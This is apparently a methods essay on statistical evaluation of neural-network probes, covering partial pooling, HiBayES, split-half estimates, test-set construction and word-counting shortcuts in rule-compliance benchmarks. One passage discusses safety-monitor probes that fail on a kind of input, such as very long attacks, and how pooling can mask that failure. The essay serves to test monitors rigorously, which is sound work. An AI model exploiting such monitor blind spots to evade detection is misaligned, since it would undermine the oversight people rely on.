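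Suppose a noun–verb probe gets 90% of [z] nouns, 80% of [ɪz] nouns and 85% of [z] verbs right, and the test set has no [ɪz] verbs. Accuracy is 5 points lower for [z] verbs than for [z] nouns, and 10 points lower for [ɪz] nouns than for [z] nouns. Subtracting both differences from 90% gives a prediction of 75% for [ɪz] verbs. This assumes that the two differences add up, and the test set can't show whether they do. If the probe's true accuracy on [ɪz] verbs were 50%, the data would look the same. A breakdown should mark such numbers as predictions or leave the cell blank.

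### Partial pooling

Partial pooling applies to every cell the adjustment that predicts how far the "best" category will fall in a new test. It gives the cell's own score this weight, and the overall average gets the rest:

weight = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

As before, τ is the standard deviation of the cells' true accuracies. A cell's standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single item's result and n is the number of items in the cell.

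If the overall accuracy is 80%, τ is 5 points and σ is 0.4, the results look like this:

| Items in the cell | Observed accuracy | Weight on own score | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0.07 | 81% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.14 | 76% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.44 | 84% |
| 200 | 95% | 0.76 | 91% |

After pooling, the perfect score on five items ends up well below the 95% on 200. A cell needs 64 items (σ²/τ²) before its own score counts as much as the average.

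Repeated occurrences of a word also add less information here than different words would. If the 50 items in the third row were ten occurrences each of five words, with a correlation of 0.5 within words, their effective number would be about nine. The weight would then fall from 0.44 to 0.12, and the pooled estimate from 84% to 81%. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found a related problem in tests of language models, where repeated runs often varied more than the usual formula for right and wrong answers predicts. A statistical model that allowed for the extra variation fitted the results much better.

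#### Where does τ come from?

The researcher can estimate τ by subtracting the expected sampling variance from the variance of the observed scores and taking the square root. Suppose 36 cells have 50 words each and their scores have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Sampling alone would give 5.7 points, so the estimate of τ is √(7.5² − 5.7²), or about 4.9 points.

This works badly when all the cells are small. With ten words per cell, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 12.6 points, and a true spread of 5 points between cells raises it only to 13.6. A standard deviation calculated from 36 cells is uncertain by about 1.6 points, so the data can't show whether the true spread is 5 points or zero. The amount of pooling then depends mostly on what the researcher assumes.

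Bayesian hierarchical models make this assumption explicit. Before seeing the data, the researcher specifies a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values for τ. The software then estimates τ and all the cells together.

#### HiBayES

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a software package from the UK AI Security Institute for such models. They recommend it especially for tests with fewer than 20 data points, and say it needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates all the cells at once. Pooling makes extreme scores in small cells less extreme, which prevents many false findings, but how well it does this depends on the prior and on whether the cells resemble one another.

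In their first example, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated accuracy of 47% on 1,257 coding problems (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions (83% to 85%). The estimated overall accuracy was halfway between the two, whereas a plain average over all the questions would be much closer to the reasoning score because there are more reasoning questions.

These intervals are almost identical to the ordinary 95% intervals, which would be 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues warn that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than their intervals and could lead to overconfidence, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side. With samples this large there is hardly any pooling, so the example doesn't show how well the method works on small cells.

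The prior would matter much more there. The model uses log(p / (1 − p)) instead of the accuracy *p*, and its prior for the standard deviation between domains favours values around 0.1 or less on that scale. Near 80% accuracy, 0.1 is only about 1.6 percentage points. If the true spread were that small, a cell would need 625 items for its own score to get half the weight. Thousands of questions easily outweighed the prior in the coding and reasoning example, but a few cells with ten words each might not. Repeating such an analysis with a wider prior would show whether the conclusions change.

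Their rule for equivalence is also risky in a small breakdown. They suggest treating two results as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. The interval for a cell with one word is so wide that it would contain almost any other, so under this rule a lack of data would count as evidence of equality.

#### Tests on small samples

*HiBayES* also covers a case with less data, in which four language models attempted 165 tasks that required tools. Each model made only about ten attempts per task at each setting, and most tasks had success rates of 0% or 100%. Ten attempts at one task therefore gave little more information than one attempt, much as ten occurrences of one word give little more than one occurrence.

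*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the same package to compare hierarchical models with ordinary confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On tasks of this type, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap of whole groups. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the hierarchical estimates are accurate, because an estimate that always stays near the overall average is stable even when it is wrong.

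Herlihy and colleagues tested accuracy more directly. Their method, which combines regression with pooling, includes a term for every attribute and every combination of attributes, but penalises large terms, so a combination affects the estimate only if the data supports it strongly enough. With no penalty, the method would give each group its ordinary score, and with an extreme penalty it would give every group the same score. With a moderate penalty, the estimate for a small group draws mainly on groups that share one of its attributes. In the speech study, that would pull the estimate for [ɪz] verbs towards other verbs and other [ɪz] words, which is more sensible than pulling it towards the overall average.

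They tested the method on the hospital data, on speech recognition for Black and white men and women, and on partly artificial data. It was considerably more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for small groups. It also did better than *Model-Based Metrics*, an earlier method that estimates a group's results by modelling the distribution of a classifier's scores. Model-Based Metrics can't handle speech recognition errors, which don't come from a classification score, but it could be used with most probes.

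In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) combined pooling with cross-validation. They analysed two classifiers' results on many data sets together, and report smaller estimation errors than when they averaged the folds of each data set separately. Their model also estimates the probability that the two classifiers are practically equivalent. The same approach could compare two probes across the categories of a breakdown.

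#### A small group that really is different

Pooling reduces the typical error but can increase the error for a cell whose true accuracy is far from the average. Suppose again that the average is 80% and τ is 5 points. For a cell with five items and a true accuracy of 85%, the observed score is typically wrong by about 16 points and the pooled estimate by about 5. If the cell's true accuracy is instead 50%, the observed score is typically wrong by 22 points and the pooled estimate by 28.

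This matters most for safety monitors, which can fail almost completely on one kind of input, as Google DeepMind's linear probe did on very long ones. If a test set had only ten attacks of that kind and the probe missed all ten, pooling with the numbers above would turn a detection rate of 0% into an estimate of 69%. The researcher should report the raw counts next to the pooled estimates and investigate cells where they differ widely. A model that allows for occasional outliers also helps, because it pulls extreme cells less towards the average.

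### Comparing two halves of the data

Before interpreting differences between cells, it helps to check whether they exceed noise. Houghton and colleagues faced a similar problem when they measured how much of a model's representation of "walk" as a verb is specific to that combination of word and part of speech, and they dealt with it by splitting their data in two.

They started with the average vector for each word in each class and divided it into four parts:

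average vector = overall mean + word effect + class effect + interaction

Suppose the vectors had only one number, with these averages:

| | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| walk | 5 | 9 |
| run | 3 | 3 |

The overall mean is 5. "Walk" is 2 above it on average and "run" 2 below, while verbs are 1 above and nouns 1 below. Adding these effects gives an expected value of 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 9, so the interaction is 1.

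Each average contains noise from the sentences in which the word happened to occur. Researchers usually measure the size of an interaction by squaring it, which makes both positive and negative noise positive, so an interaction would seem to exist even if there were none.

Houghton and colleagues instead split the occurrences of each word and class into two random halves, and estimated the interaction in each. If the true interaction is γ and the errors are e₁ and e₂, the product of the two estimates is

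(γ + e₁) · (γ + e₂) = γ² + γ · e₁ + γ · e₂ + e₁ · e₂

If the errors are independent and average zero, the last three terms also average zero, so the product is right on average, however noisy the halves are. It can be negative in a particular sample, which is a sign that the effect is too small to measure. The researchers redrew the halves 200 times to judge whether each effect was distinguishable from zero.

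#### How they validated it

They first trained small neural networks on artificial languages with known word effects, class effects and interactions. When a language had no interaction, the method still found one in 45% of the networks that could represent interactions. These findings may have been correct, because such networks can develop interactions during training that aren't in the language.

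To separate the two explanations, they created 252,000 artificial sets of vectors with no network involved and built the effects in directly. These are the results for 24 observations per word and class, with vectors as long as those in real language models:

| True share of the interaction | Median estimate | Middle 95% of estimates | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 0.0–0.9% | 5% |
| 3% | 3.2% | 2.0–4.2% | 100% |
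| 10% | 10.1% | 9.1–10.9% | 100% |
| 24% | 24.2% | 23.3–24.9% | 100% |

The method's median estimate for a true share of 10% was still 10.0% when the variation between sentences (the noise) was 50 times as large as the variation between words and classes. False detections were more common with very short vectors, reaching 14% for the class effect when vectors had eight numbers.

These simulations used independent noise, but the noise in real texts may not be independent. If "walk" occurs ten times as a noun in one story about a dog, a random split puts some of those sentences in each half. Both halves then share the story's peculiarities, so their agreement looks like a real effect. Houghton and colleagues checked separately that context explained only a small part of the interaction in the last layer. In a speech study, it would be safer to put all of a reader's recordings in the same half.

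#### Using it on a breakdown

The same idea works for a table of accuracies. The researcher splits the words in each cell into two halves, calculates how far the cell's accuracy is from the average in each half, and multiplies the two differences. A cell that is 8 points above average in one half and 2 above in the other contributes 16, and one that is 5 above and 5 below contributes −25. The average of these products over all the cells estimates τ², the quantity that partial pooling needs. If the estimate is close to zero or negative, there is little reason to interpret the ranking of the cells.

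The result describes the breakdown as a whole, so it can't show which cell is unusual. Every cell it covers also needs at least two words. The [ɪz] verbs would have one word in each half, and "hearts" can only be divided into separate recordings of the same word.

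## When is it worth building a larger or purpose-made test set?

If a conclusion depends on a cell with one word or none, the researcher needs more test items, because no statistical method can make up for the missing words. Existing data may already contain them, so it is best to look there before making new ones.

### Recordings that are new only to the probe

Gauthier and colleagues trained their word probe on 100 of the 960 hours of speech used to train Wav2Vec. The other 860 hours are new to the probe, though not to Wav2Vec, and are about 160 times as long as the five-hour test set. The researchers did not report testing the probe on those hours, so what follows is an inference from their published design.

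OpenSLR, the site that hosts LibriSpeech, lists three training sets and four small sets for development and testing. Panayotov and colleagues give these sizes for the training sets and test-clean:

| Set | Hours | Readers | New to the word probe | New to Wav2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train-clean-100 | 100.6 | 251 | no | no |
| train-clean-360 | 363.6 | 921 | yes | no |
| train-other-500 | 496.7 | 1,166 | yes | no |
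| test-clean | 5.4 | 40 | yes | yes |

According to the corpus description on DagsHub, each reader's recordings belong to only one set, so the larger sets also provide new voices. GitHub's *librispeech alignments* has the start and end times of the words in all seven sets, so the researcher can skip the most laborious step. The researcher should still check that none of the 860 hours was used to choose the probe's settings.

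The 360-hour set is the better place to start. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr*, the corpus's creators ranked readers by how many errors a speech recogniser made on their recordings, then split the list roughly in the middle. The "other" sets contain the readers whose recordings produced more errors, so a lower score on train-other-500 could simply reflect harder recordings.

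A word that occurs only three times in the 100-hour set should occur about 11 times in the 360-hour set, with a 98% chance of reaching the minimum of five. The 860 hours also contain about 55,000 word types that the 100-hour set lacks. Many are too rare to use, but a word that averages one occurrence per 100 hours has a 37% chance of being absent from the probe's training data and would still occur eight or nine times, on average, in the 860 hours.

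These recordings would be most useful for measuring the word probe's lead over Wav2Vec, because the probe wasn't trained to pull together the word occurrences in them. Wav2Vec learned from both sets, so if the lead shrank, some of the original lead was probably specific to the probe's training recordings. The larger set could also fill many of the cells that were empty in test-clean.

It couldn't show whether Wav2Vec represents word endings the same way in new speech. The word probe only transforms Wav2Vec's vectors, so if those vectors are unusually good for familiar recordings, both methods benefit. Comparing the 360-hour set with test-clean could check this, using the same words, the same number of occurrences and equally long ranking lists. Both sets are random selections from the same "clean" pool, so a clear difference would suggest that familiarity matters. But test-clean has so few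 usable words that only a large difference would be clear.

Adding the other three small sets would also help. All four together have 11,126 recordings, compared with 2,620 in test-clean alone, and contain roughly 20 hours of speech that Wav2Vec did not train on. A word that occurs 50 times in the 100 hours would have about a 97% chance of occurring at least five times in the four sets, compared with 11% in test-clean. But two of the sets deliberately include difficult readers, and the researcher would have to find out whether anyone used the development sets to choose settings for Wav2Vec or the probe.

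If 20 hours are still too few, the researcher could use the corpus described in VoxKitchen's *Multilingual LibriSpeech*, which has 44,500 hours of English audiobooks. These recordings come from LibriVox, the same source as LibriSpeech, so the researcher would first have to remove any that are in both corpora.

### Making a harder test from old data

Researchers can also re-split data by difficulty. In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) trained probes on easy examples and tested them on hard ones. They argued that a probe relying on superficial patterns would fail on the hard examples, while one that extracts grammatical knowledge from the network should do better.

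The training and test sets each had 1,000 sentences. One task was to name the grammatical relation between two words in a sentence, such as subject and verb, from their BERT vectors. A probe trained only on neighbouring words never got above 46% accuracy on words more than four positions apart. Adding pairs two positions apart to the training set raised the best accuracy to 62%. A control probe, trained on pairs at every distance, reached up to 85% on the same distant pairs. Without this control, a low score could just mean that the test items are hard for any probe.

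They also trained a part-of-speech probe on words used with their most common tag and tested it on words used with another tag. Depending on the layer, its accuracy was 23 to 42 points below that of an ordinary probe on an ordinary test set. The control probe was 11 to 35 points below that same baseline, so much of the drop came from the test words being harder. When they measured difficulty by sentence length, the part-of-speech probe was never more than 3 points below its control.

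Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that a probe can fail the test even when the network has the knowledge, because the probe may have learned from other features that worked well enough on the easy examples. Some grammatical relations also rarely connect neighbouring words, so the easy training set may have contained hardly any examples of them. These splits test how a probe generalises, but they don't add words to any cell.

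### Collecting words for each cell

Adding speech at random fills a small cell slowly, because most of the new words belong to cells that already have plenty. To sample by cell instead, the researcher decides which comparisons matter, lists the words that qualify for each cell, and searches for those words.

For example, the speech study includes only two verbs that take [ɪz], but English has many more unambiguous ones, such as "teach", "vanish" and "encourage". Forms like "vanishes" are probably scarce in LibriSpeech because novels are mostly told in the past tense. Searching the transcripts of the unused 860 hours would show how many of these forms occur often enough, and plays or instruction manuals might supply others.

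A well-chosen test set can be small. The 36 cells in the breakdown combine only six categories of words. With 20 word pairs in each category and five occurrences of each form, the test needs 6 × 20 × 2 × 5 = 1,200 occurrences. If each one is in a separate 15-word sentence, the set has 18,000 words, or less than two hours of speech at LibriSpeech's average rate. That could fill every cell, although 20 pairs per category would reveal only very large differences.

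#### Fifty new words or fifty more occurrences?

Suppose a cell has ten words with five occurrences each, and the researcher can add 50 occurrences. They can come from the same ten words or from 50 new ones. These are the effective sample sizes:

| Correlation within words | Before | 50 more occurrences of the same words | 50 new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 53 | 86 |
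| 0.5 | 17 | 18 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 11 | 61 |

The last column assumes that the average gives less weight to each occurrence of a repeated word. When the correlation is 0.5 and accuracy is 80%, adding more occurrences of the same words reduces the standard error from 9.8 to 9.4 percentage points, while adding new words instead reduces it to 4.9.

If every word needs at least five occurrences, the same effort adds only ten new words. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is then 33, still much better than 18. Adding more occurrences of the existing words is the better choice if the claim is about particular words, or if the test already includes every word in the category, as it might with Portuguese articles.

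Putting the same number of examples in each cell changes what the overall score means. Suppose a probe gets 95% of common nouns and 65% of rare verbs right, and the nouns are nine times as frequent as the verbs in ordinary text. The probe's overall accuracy on these words is 92% in ordinary text but 80% on a test set with equal numbers of each. The researcher can report each cell separately and weight the cells by their natural frequencies when calculating the total.

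#### A large test set doesn't fix the training set

In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) compared seven methods of turning a sentence into a vector on nine English tasks, each with 10,000 test items. They varied the probe's training set from 2,000 to 100,000 items. If training set size didn't affect the comparison, the methods' scores at any two sizes would be almost perfectly correlated.

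The average correlation was above 0.8 for three kinds of probe and about 0.6 for the fourth. For the least similar pair of training sizes, it was between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on the kind of probe. The researchers counted weakly supported correlations as zero, which exaggerates the instability, but some of it is probably real. Even when a large test set measures each probe's accuracy precisely, the ranking of the networks can still depend on how much training data the probes had.

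A lack of labels can also limit a test set, and filling such gaps takes more annotation rather than more text. Eger and colleagues left out two tasks for Georgian because the corpus lacked the necessary grammatical annotation. They also describe an earlier study that excluded any combination of task and language with fewer than 10,000 examples, which left it with five languages.

### Templates, minimal pairs and recordings

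Ordinary text rarely contains two sentences that differ only in the property a researcher wants to test, so researchers often write their own. A template is a sentence with a gap, such as "I see the ___", which they fill with different words in turn. A minimal pair is two items that differ in one respect, such as "bays" and "base".

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested the same findings on natural and constructed text. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each of a network's vectors as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope each number, called a latent, stands for something people can recognise. This autoencoder had 131,072 latents for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B.

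For each of 17 parts of speech, they looked for a small group of latents such that at least one was active on 95% of the training words. They then checked these groups on the test split of the same corpus and on a controlled set of 160 nouns and 20 verbs in sentences like "There is a dog" and "I walk":

| | Natural test split | Controlled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| How often the right group was active | 95% or more for most parts of speech | 94% on average |
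| Groups active per word | three to four | about five |

The second row is a rough calculation because the researchers measured overlap differently for each set. In both tests, the right group usually responds, but several wrong groups respond as well. In the controlled sentences, only 19% of responses came from the right group.

The researchers traced part of this overlap to latents that respond to the first word of a sentence, whatever that word is. When they put "1." in front of a sentence, the activity moved from "I" to "1". The first word is one of about 18 in a sentence from the natural corpus but one of two in "I walk", so short templates make the problem much more prominent. Adding an adverb and then punctuation raised the share of correct responses from 16% to 19%, as we would expect if the first word caused some of the errors.

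The natural split also showed that the right group was active on only 89% of symbols and 73% of words in the miscellaneous category "X". The controlled set couldn't show this because it contained neither. Its templates also reuse the same few words, so however many sentences they produce, the results for verbs depend on 20 verbs, and in some templates the result for determiners depends on "the" alone.

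Speech researchers can record their own items. If 20 people each read one sentence for every form in the 120 word pairs above, each person would read 240 sentences in about 22 minutes, and the researcher would have every form in 20 voices. Carefully read lists may sound different from audiobooks, so it helps to include some words that already occur in natural recordings and compare the scores on the new and existing recordings.

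Synthetic speech is cheaper than natural recordings, but repeated outputs from one artificial voice may be nearly identical and so add little information. The probe might also score well only on that voice. Including words with natural recordings would help detect this.

### Cells that the language can't fill

More data can't balance the speech study's 35 choices between words such as "bays" and "base", because English has suitable sets of words only for the [z] ending. Even those sets seem nearly used up, since the researchers' list already includes pairs as unusual as "Hahn's" and "Hans", "Julia's" and "Julius", and "true's" and "truce".

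A model that added [z] to everything would pass this test. Gauthier and colleagues reply that, in the main analysis, the same kinds of analogy predicted words ending in [s] and [ɪz] about as well as words ending in [z]. This is a good argument against a general preference for [z], but it is indirect because it comes from a different task and from speech the probe had trained on.

A speaker or a synthesiser could produce "lipz", the missing counterpart to "lips", but the network might avoid it only because it sounds unlike any English word. Invented words are more useful if they follow the sound rules of the language. For example, a made-up verb such as "to plish" could take the ending [ɪz]. This approach doesn't work for Portuguese articles, because a made-up article would not be a Portuguese article.

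### When counting words is enough

Constructed items can contain cues that reveal the answer without the network. If every noun in a test follows "the" and every verb follows "I", the previous word is enough to tell them apart. A probe might score 100% by detecting that word in the network's vectors, and the researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the network encodes the difference between nouns and verbs.

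Sadhu and colleagues checked for such shortcuts in seven public benchmarks on compliance with written rules. They compared their probe with a model that only counts words, giving more weight to rare ones and ignoring their order. These were the AUROCs:

| Benchmark | Word counting | Probe | The researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | too easy |
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | too easy |
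| SafePyramid | over 0.90 | 0.871 | too easy |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | too easy |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | usable |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | usable |

The researchers called a benchmark too easy if word counting scored highly and the probe did not clearly beat it. In OmniCompliance, the benchmark they used for most of their experiments, deleting the rules raised the word-counting score from 0.896 to 0.931. Human experts had labelled AIReg-Bench's 120 documents, but most of the labels could still be predicted from writing style.

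SafePyramid has the opposite shortcut. Word counting scored above 0.90 when given only the rule and exactly 0.500 when given only the conversation, so the researchers' general claim that these models never use the rule doesn't fit this benchmark.

A shortcut in the test set doesn't always help a probe trained on other data. The word-counting model scored 0.982 on DynaBench when it was cross-validated within the test set. When Sadhu and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's separate training set, it did little better than chance on the test items. A word-counting baseline should therefore use the same training and test items as the probe it is compared with.

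Matched pairs can remove these cues. On a set of closely matched pairs from SafePyramid, word-based features and the probe both scored 0.500. Sadhu and colleagues describe the pairs once as the same conversation under different rules and once as the same rule with opposite labels, so it is unclear which cue the matching removed.

Their own benchmark crosses two rules with two cases. In one example, the first rule lets a bank use simplified checks for dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and the second rule swaps the limits. The cases are a retail account and an institutional account, each with a balance of $2,500. Simplified checks break the first rule for the retail account and the second rule for the institutional one.

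Each rule and each case appears once with each label. A word-counting model gives a combination a score of *r* + *s*, where *r* comes from the words of the rule and *s* from the words of the case. The two violations then have a total score of

(r₁ + s₁) + (r₂ + s₂) = r₁ + r₂ + s₁ + s₂

and the two compliant combinations have exactly the same total, so the model can't give violations higher scores on average. It scored 0.500 on the 200 sets, as intended. The best probe that the researchers trained on these sets had an AUROC of 0.670 and got all four combinations right in 11% of them, compared with 6.25% for guessing.
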